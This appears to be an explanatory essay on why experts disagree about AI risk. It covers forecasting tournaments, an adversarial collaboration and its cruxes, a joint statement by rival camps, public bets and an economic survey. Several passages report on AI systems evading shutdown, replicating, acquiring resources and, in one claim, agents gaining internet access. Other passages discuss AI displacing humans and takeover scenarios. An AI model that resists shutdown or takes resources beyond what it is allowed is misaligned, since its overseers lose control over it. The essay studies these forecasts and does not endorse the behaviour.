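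*AI is Not Normal Technology* quotes Narayanan and Kapoor as viewing superintelligent AI as "incoherent as usually conceptualized", partly because nobody can measure intelligence on a single scale. AI Futures Project replies that nobody can measure size on a single scale either, yet a jumbo jet is clearly larger than a person. This answers the point about measurement, but not what Narayanan and Kapoor call the more important point, that we should ask how much power AI gives people, meaning the ability to change their environment.

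Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting world events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. It is unfair to say they called this impossible. They reasoned that chance limits how well anyone can do, and people can test both predictions. They wrote that they were not claiming progress would stop, and that they didn't know what would come later. AI Futures Project sees no reason to put the limit at the human level, and notes that human forecasters have kept getting better since the 1980s. That makes a higher limit plausible, but AI Futures Project concedes in a footnote that the limits to forecasting "could be anywhere", including where they are now.

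The two groups are closer on policy. The reply calls Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies" and, like them, supports incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Members of both groups later wrote a joint statement.

### Why a possibility can feel like more

Narayanan and Kapoor later wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that contradictory worldviews can "each seem tautological to those who subscribe to them". Psychology offers some reasons why the same argument can seem conclusive to one person and empty to another.

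In *Prospect Theory*, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1979) asked 72 people to choose between a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning 5,000 and a certain gain of 5. Both options have the same expected value, but 72% took the gamble. When the gains were changed to losses, 83% preferred to lose 5 for certain. They also discuss a forced game of Russian roulette. Most people would pay more to remove the only bullet than to reduce four bullets to three, although each change lowers the chance of death by one sixth.

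In 1992 they fitted a curve to choices of this kind. It gives the weight, w, that a probability p has in a decision:

w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c)

For losses, c was about 0.69. With that value, a 1% chance gets a weight of about 4%, while going from 50% to 51% adds about 0.6 percentage points to the weight. Going from impossible to a 1% chance therefore adds roughly six times as much weight as an equal step in the middle.

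If people treat AI in the same way, proof that a catastrophe is possible could influence them far more than it should change their forecasts. That would also explain why people are so tempted to argue about whether the risk is zero. But these weights describe how people choose between gambles with stated odds, not what they believe. *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Ralph Hertwig and colleagues, 2004) found that people who learn the odds by experience often give rare events too little weight. Nobody can learn the odds of extinction that way, so it is unclear how far either result applies.

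In *How We Know What Isn't So*, the psychologist Thomas Gilovich (1991) describes a bias in which we ask "Can I believe it?" about things we want to be true and "Must I believe it?" about things we don't. A bare possibility is enough to answer yes to the first question, but almost never to the second. Someone who hopes for superintelligence can accept the human brain as sufficient evidence that it will come, while someone who dislikes the idea can correctly point out that the brain doesn't prove this.

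Gilovich later tested the idea with Erica Dawson and Dennis Regan in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task* (2002). Participants had to choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. Most people look for cards that fit the rule, when they should look for cards that could break it. Participants did far better when the rule implied that they would die early, because they wanted it to be false.

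We can't tell from this bias which side is right about AI. Mitchell told The Hub that some AI scientists want to believe their work is changing the world, and Tegmark compared people who dismiss the risk to characters in *Don't Look Up*, a film about denial of an approaching comet. Either could be right about their opponents' motives and wrong about AI. The card experiment also suggests that people who dislike a conclusion are good at finding its flaws, so opponents are useful for checking an argument.

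### What podcast guests disagree about

To find where the arguments diverge, Koçak and colleagues used language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman interview podcast said about AI in episodes from April 2018 to March 2026. Two models independently broke each guest's reasoning into conclusions and premises, and a third combined their results. The analysis sorted the premises into five types: present facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. Most of the 1,943 conclusions it identified rested on at least one premise that the speaker never stated and the models had to infer.

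The models then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones on the same topic and judged whether one person could hold both. Where the two were incompatible, they looked for the "root" disagreements, which don't depend on any other:

| | Existential risk | Jobs | Human relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Opposing pairs that contradict each other** | 82% | 37% | 26% |
| **Root disagreements about causes** | 40% | 38% | 42% |
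| **About forecasts** | 26% | 48% | 11% |
| **About values** | 11% | 7% | 33% |
| **About present facts** | 19% | 8% | 7% |

Some of the disagreement is about definitions. On existential risk, though, the sides mostly disagree about what would cause what, for example whether many good AIs could contain a bad one, and about what will happen. They disagree much less about whether extinction would be bad. The abstract of an earlier version of *Why They Disagree* reported no significant disagreement on moral values over existential risk or jobs, but in the newer figures about one in nine root disagreements on existential risk concerns values. Values matter more for AI companions, where people disagree about whether an artificial friendship can be as good as a human one, though that sample is small.

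The top row shows how often the two sides answer different questions. On jobs, nearly two thirds of the opposing pairs don't contradict each other, so one person could consistently accept both conclusions. Even pairs that conflict can agree on a lot. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs. Altman thinks the transition will make society richer and is no cause for concern, while Dalio thinks it is an emergency because the gains will be unequal.

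The percentages depend on the models' judgement. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted chains of reasoning, but that check did not cover the comparisons. The models counted LeCun and Yampolskiy as contradicting each other, which is correct if Yampolskiy means that nobody can control superintelligence, but not if he means only that nobody can guarantee its safety. Most of the paired guests never spoke to each other, and a conversation might have cleared up some disagreements and revealed others. Lex Fridman's guests are mainly experts and public figures, so the results may not hold for the general public.

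Koçak and colleagues suggest that research and critical tests could narrow disagreements about causes, and that new evidence could settle disagreements about forecasts. Understanding the other side's reasons may not be enough alone, because experts who spent months examining them mostly kept their views.

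## What have better-structured disagreements achieved?

Researchers have tried slower forms of debate, in which opponents have weeks or months to talk, and are asked to put numbers on their beliefs and say in advance what evidence would change their minds. Speakers in a stage debate have only a couple of hours and are rewarded for winning over the audience.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a large early attempt at structured disagreement, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. It brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues,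 2025) reports that after four months of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's views.

Some readers blamed the format, suspecting that many superforecasters had never properly considered the arguments for AI risk, that discussion had dwindled, and that the best advocates hadn't taken part. The institute ran a smaller, more intensive study the next year to test these explanations.

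### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work on a joint study and agree beforehand on what evidence would help decide between their views. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes one about AI that ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts, all of whom had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100. The 11 worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, suggested many of them.

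The two groups disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that kept either the human population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Moderators ran about 35 one-hour video calls between opponents, who had to summarise each other's views and then look for evidence that might change those views. By the end, the median sceptic's estimate of the risk moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median worried participant's moved from 25% to 20%.

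Even that fall to 20% had little to do with the sceptics. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said it was because of how governments and the public had responded to GPT-4, which had just come out.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. In a final survey, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and the worried group's account of the sceptics' case largely matched the sceptics' own. Both lists included the points that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the arguments for AI risk are mostly theoretical. The sceptics had clearly encountered the arguments that critics of the tournament thought they had missed, although a person can summarise an argument without appreciating its strength.

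The organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, so the study was likely to end in disagreement. Someone who has kept a forecast below 1% through a four-month tournament will probably keep it there for another two months. But the tournament hadn't selected its superforecasters for their views on AI, and they hadn't changed their forecasts either.

### When would AI take over from people?

Both groups thought powerful AI was very likely this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median worried participant gave 88%. Proving to the sceptics that such AI is possible would therefore have changed almost nothing.

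They disagreed about what would happen next. Participants gave the year by which they expected AI to have displaced humans as "the primary force that determines what happens in the future". The median answer was 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics, three of whom answered "never". The sceptics thought that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, and that machines would acquire physical skills more slowly than mental ones. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, because it cost too much or because they collectively decided not to. The worried group put the chance at 4%.

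Part of the 405-year gap may come from the wording. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether AI would count as the primary force if people simply followed the advice of AIs that served their interests. Some participants didn't regard displacement as a bad outcome.

The groups came closer when they considered more kinds of harm over a longer period. The organisers asked about extinction caused by AI, a halving of the population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10. These are the median chances of at least one of them happening:

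| Period | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

(Each figure is a separate median, so the columns don't add up exactly.)

Nobody has a record of forecasting accurately over 100 years, let alone 1,000, so the similar totals are weak evidence about the future, but they do show what the sceptics believed. The sceptics' 0.12% was their estimate of the chance of an extreme outcome before a particular date, and they didn't think AI was harmless. One of them wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

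### How to score a crux

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view of the larger dispute. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of which would be answered by 2030, and collected forecasts on the most promising. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how high they would put the risk of catastrophe if it happened. The organisers then calculated what each person's estimate of that risk would have to be if the event didn't happen.

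Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary forecaster, Alice, who puts the risk at 20%. She gives a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid being shut down, and she would then raise her estimate to 28%. If it doesn't happen, her estimate has to fall to 15.7%, because her two possible future estimates must average out at the present one:

0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% = 20%

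The "value of information" of a crux is how much its answer would reduce a person's uncertainty on average. For a probability p, we can measure uncertainty by

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

This is zero when p is 0 or 1 and highest when p is 50%. The share of Alice's uncertainty that the answer would remove, on average, is

1 − [0.35 × H(0.28) + 0.65 × H(0.157)] / H(0.20) ≈ 2.1%

Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would score 100%. Alice's 2.1% is low on that scale, but it is about as high as the worried group's best cruxes scored for its median member.

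A second measure, the "value of discrimination", is how much closer an answer would bring two people. The leading crux on this measure was whether METR (then known as ARC Evals) or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best models could devise ways to replicate on their own, acquire resources, and evade deactivation "in the wild". This was the most helpful crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a worried participant.

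Rosenberg and colleagues work through one typical pair, under the aliases Blake and Yael:

| | Blake's estimate of the risk | Yael's estimate | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the time of the study | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find the three abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, and the organisers combined these into 22.2%. The average gap after 2030 is then 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or 21.7 points, about one point less than before. Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, on which the reduction is 5.35%.

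Even a good crux can push opponents further apart, as a positive finding would for this pair. The gap shrinks on average because the evaluators will probably find nothing, and Yael will then worry less.

The 5% is an average over possible futures, most of which contain no surprise. The median sceptic would raise the estimate of the risk tenfold, to 1%, if evaluators found the three abilities, but gave that finding only a 1% chance. A low estimate always limits the chance of a large increase. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1% or higher, since the average of the later estimates would then exceed 0.1%. The expected change can therefore be small even if something alarming would cause a large one.

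Other questions show how little common ground the groups had. Among questions that would be answered by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If three out of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median worried participant would lower their estimate to 6%, but the median sceptic wouldn't change theirs. For the median pair, learning the answer would increase disagreement by about 10% on average.

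Participants also disagreed about whether some evidence would suggest a higher or lower risk. The worried group gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%. Ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would mean a higher risk of catastrophe, eight thought it would mean a lower one, and four thought it would make no difference. Some saw such growth as a sign of dangerously capable AI, while others saw it as a sign that people had learned to control AI.

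These conditional forecasts can change a lot depending on how long people spend on them. One question supposed that AI had caused two disasters by 2030, the second worse than the first. The worried participants' median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question, but 17% when they spent an hour. The organisers also didn't ask what people would think if several surprising things happened together, although such a combination might close more of the gap than any single crux.

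### The cruxes so far

The question about METR remains open until the end of 2030. The reviews METR published in October 2026 suggest that the answer so far is no, since METR judged the risk from Anthropic's July models to be low mainly because their capabilities were limited. But those reviews covered only one company's models and had a different purpose. If Yudkowsky and his co-authors are right that groups of OpenAI's agents acquired resources and internet access, there is already some evidence of one of the three abilities. The crux requires an evaluator to conclude that models have all three.

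Another of the study's questions appears to have been answered. It asked whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of David Hilbert's unsolved problems, or the Collatz conjecture, a puzzle about sequences of whole numbers. The median worried participant gave this a 10% chance and the median sceptic 20%. AI has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem and, with Alpöge, the Riemann hypothesis, so both estimates were too low, especially the worried group's.

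Participants had also said how this should change their estimates of the risk. Among the worried participants, the median estimate was 20% if AI solved such a problem and about 24% if it didn't. Among the sceptics, the figures were 0.12% and 0.10%. So by their own account, this major achievement should barely affect the dispute. Without those earlier answers, either side could now present the proofs as support for its view.

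People may not react as they predicted. The worried participants had mostly expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, but several lowered them during the study because governments had started to pay attention.

### What two opposing camps agree on

*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* had already argued in print. In July 2025, members of both teams looked for cruxes in person at a two-day workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. They tried to find strong disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, failed.

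The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then drafted a joint statement, which both groups revised until they were satisfied. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* sets out 11 points of agreement. Several depend on the term "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt, work on its own and cooperate at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything they can, but faster and more cheaply.

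Five of the points are about what AI will do:

- Until strong AGI exists, AI will be a normal technology, which spreads gradually and works mostly as a tool.
- Strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived in the next decade.
- AI will probably soon match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks.
- AI may still fail at everyday tasks at the end of the decade, and strong AGI probably won't arrive before 2029.
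- AI will matter at least as much as the internet.

The other six are about what people should do. Both groups say that alignment is unsolved, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that AI must not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons. They want companies to be open about safety and accept independent audits, and governments to build up their own expertise. They think the spread of AI through the economy is generally good. They also say that a rapid increase in AI's abilities would be dangerous if it happened in secret.

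A year later, we can compare some of the predictions with events:

| What both groups expected | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI could beat experts on the main benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | On course: the best models complete nearly all of METR's older tasks |
| Before strong AGI, AI will speed up research, but not dramatically | In doubt: METR estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as in 2024 and 2025 |
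| Before strong AGI, AI won't be able to work on its own for long periods | In doubt: models complete software tasks that take a person about a week |
| In early 2029, AI still won't discover new science independently | Overtaken in mathematics |
| In early 2029, people will still do most jobs | Holding: even the best agent fails at more than half of the projects in the Remote Labor Index |

The prediction about science is the clearest miss. OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture three years before the date in the statement, and someone who read the prediction in 2025 would hardly have expected AI to settle famous conjectures within a year. A defender could say that mathematics isn't an experimental science, or that a model doesn't work independently if people choose the problem. Epoch AI also found that two models couldn't match a recent training method developed by humans,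 which suggests that discovery is harder where ideas have to be tested by experiment.

The two entries marked "in doubt" depend on how we read their wording. Whether a doubling of speed is "dramatic" is a matter of taste. The week in METR's result is how long a person would need for the work, so it doesn't prove that agents can work unsupervised for a week.

Agreement on when strong AGI would arrive was always weak. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect it any time soon, whereas Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland of *AI 2027* only barely accepted "probably not before 2029". Their median forecasts were 2030, 2033 and 2035, respectively. Kokotajlo has since brought forward his forecast for a related milestone, automated coding, by more than a year.

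Some of the agreement was on statements that people with very different forecasts can accept. Both groups thought it "possible" that AI would beat experts on the benchmarks by 2028, and neither would be "that surprised" if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. Someone who gives an event a 20% chance and someone who gives it an 80% chance can both call it possible.

They also disagreed about what benchmark scores would mean. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years, whatever the scores show. *AI 2027* treats some benchmarks as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. So when a model reaches the top of a benchmark, both sides can say they expected it.

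A reader asked in the comments what observable evidence in the next two or three years would most change each group's mind. The authors had written that they were working together on measurements that could distinguish their two futures. Until those measurements exist, the statement is more useful for its policy proposals, which don't depend on who is right. It also gives outsiders a standard to hold companies to. For example, it calls for information about the latest capabilities to reach the public quickly, and Anthropic's cuts to METR's October 2026 assessment fell short of that.

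### Forecasts and bets with a deadline

In 2021 and 2022, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated at great length how smoothly AI would advance. Christiano expected fairly smooth progress, while Yudkowsky expected more sudden jumps. They also struggled to find near-term events to which they gave clearly different probabilities. One of the few they found was whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%.

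AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Yudkowsky had thought this at least twice as likely as Christiano had, so an observer who had trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky by at least two to one. This is modest evidence about who forecasts AI mathematics better. It supports Yudkowsky's view that AI advances in sudden jumps only to the extent that this view led to his higher estimate. Christiano had also given less than a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem in one of these contests, and the systems that reached gold in 2025 did not solve that year's hardest problem.

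Participants in the 2022 tournament had forecast the same achievement. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts. These are the average probabilities that each group gave to what actually happened on the four AI benchmarks:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
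|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each outcome at least twice the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1 if the results were independent, but all four reflect the same improvement in language models, so the evidence is much weaker than that. Both groups also gave each outcome a probability below 50%.

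The experts did worse on climate technology. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the price was $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither group's typical member did better than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend.

The institute had hoped to use this record to judge whose long-range forecasts to trust. It found no significant link between participants' accuracy and their estimates of any existential risk, including AI, so the results don't vindicate either camp. A link may appear when more questions have answers, but skill at forecasting from clear past data may not carry over to events that have never happened. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* observed that the groups reached similar forecasts where they had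 such data and split over events without precedent.

More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, that would be a considerable success for the experts, but it would not show whether AGI was dangerous.

In December 2024, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, made a broader bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, about what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. Their ten tasks include understanding a new film, writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, making a Nobel-level discovery, and turning written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. If AI can do at least eight, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses; otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to one Marcus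 chooses.

We can infer more about Brundage's beliefs than Marcus's from the odds. Brundage risks $20,000 to win $2,000, so judged on money alone, he should take the bet only if he thinks he has at least a 91% chance of winning (20,000/22,000). Marcus should accept it even if he thinks AI has an 80% chance of managing eight tasks. Either of them may care more about the publicity than the donations, so we shouldn't infer their exact beliefs from the stakes.

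The bet has a year to run. AI's long Lean proofs suggest that the proof-checking task is within reach, but judges will have to decide whether a book deserves a Pulitzer. AI must complete eight of the ten tasks for Marcus to lose, so he could win even if it transforms mathematics and programming.

### Is the dispute about pace or about effects?

A forecast of AI's effect on the economy depends on how capable AI becomes and how those capabilities affect the economy. People whose forecasts differ may not know which of these they disagree about. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) designed the survey in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* to separate the two. They surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public.

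Respondents forecast the American economy first with everything taken into account, and then under each of three scenarios for AI's abilities in 2030. They also gave the probability of each scenario. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks.

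A person's overall forecast should be the average of the three conditional forecasts, weighted by those probabilities:

expected growth = P(slow) × growth if slow + P(moderate) × growth if moderate + P(rapid) × growth if rapid

Two people can therefore disagree for different reasons. Suppose, to simplify, that there are only two scenarios. Anna and Ben both expect growth of 4% a year if AI progress is rapid and 2% otherwise, but Anna gives rapid progress a 20% chance and Ben gives it 60%. Their forecasts are 2.4% and 3.2%, and better evidence about the pace of progress would bring their forecasts together. Carol and Dev both give rapid progress a 40% chance and expect 2% growth without it, but with it Carol expects 2.5% and Dev expects 8%. Their forecasts are 2.2% and 4.4%, and no measurement of AI's abilities would help them agree.

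A variance decomposition divides the spread of everyone's forecasts between two sources, the pace of AI progress and the effects of highly capable AI. Karger and colleagues found that the experts' disagreement about the long run came mainly from the effects. They present this as evidence against the economist Cunningham's argument that pace is the main source of disagreement. They also found more disagreement within each group than between groups, so we can infer little about someone's forecast from knowing that they are an economist or work for an AI company.

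The forecasts were fairly moderate. The average economist gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress by 2030, yet the median respondent in every group expected economic growth of only 2.5% a year, compared with about 2% in typical official and private forecasts. Even in the rapid scenario, economists expected growth of 3.5%, and they thought the share of adults working or looking for work would fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. Answers varied much more for that scenario than in the overall forecasts, so the apparent consensus depended partly on how likely people thought the rapid scenario was.

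The survey's scenarios describe AI in 2030, while its long-run questions are about 2050. Two economists could imagine the same AI in 2030 but disagree about how much it will improve over the next 20 years. The decomposition would count that as a disagreement about AI's effects, although it is about the pace of AI progress. The finding might therefore be weaker if the scenarios ran to 2050.

It also doesn't carry over directly to existential risk. In the adversarial collaboration, both groups expected powerful AI this century, and much of their dispute was about its effects. But another main source of disagreement, according to Rosenberg and colleagues, was how long AI would take to far surpass human ability in every relevant domain. Evidence that this will happen sooner than the sceptics think could matter a great deal to them, even if evidence about ordinary benchmarks does not.

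### Sharper disagreements

In all of these formats, people commit themselves to a probability, a date or a sum of money before they know the outcome. That makes it harder to change the criteria after a success or to recast a missed forecast as a claim about what is possible. It also gives outsiders something to check. We know that the worried group gave AI lower odds in mathematics than the sceptics did only because both groups wrote down a number in 2023.

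These efforts have not ended the disputes. The two sides' views barely changed during the tournament and the adversarial collaboration, and the joint statement did not settle the long-term dispute. Participants now know more precisely what they disagree about, but that is little help to a government waiting for them to agree.

Adversarial collaboration has a slightly better record elsewhere in science. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, heard from 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 such projects, mostly in psychology and related fields. Most thought the work was of high quality. They rarely gave up their original theory, but they often came away with a more nuanced understanding of the problem.

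Those answers probably make the method look better than it is. Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people, and nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied. Tetlock also helped run both the tournament and the AI study, and has long promoted the approach. More importantly, the scholars could run an experiment together and see the result within a year or two. The participants in the AI study had only forecasts to compare, and nobody will know until 2100 whether the median worried participant or the median sceptic was closer to the truth.

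Showing where a disagreement lies can still save effort. If two people disagree about whether capable AI would seek power, another year of benchmark scores won't help them much, but a well-controlled experiment on how models behave might. And some decisions don't require them to agree. One sceptic in the 2023 study thought there should be "no difference in the policy response" whether the chance that AI would kill 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%.
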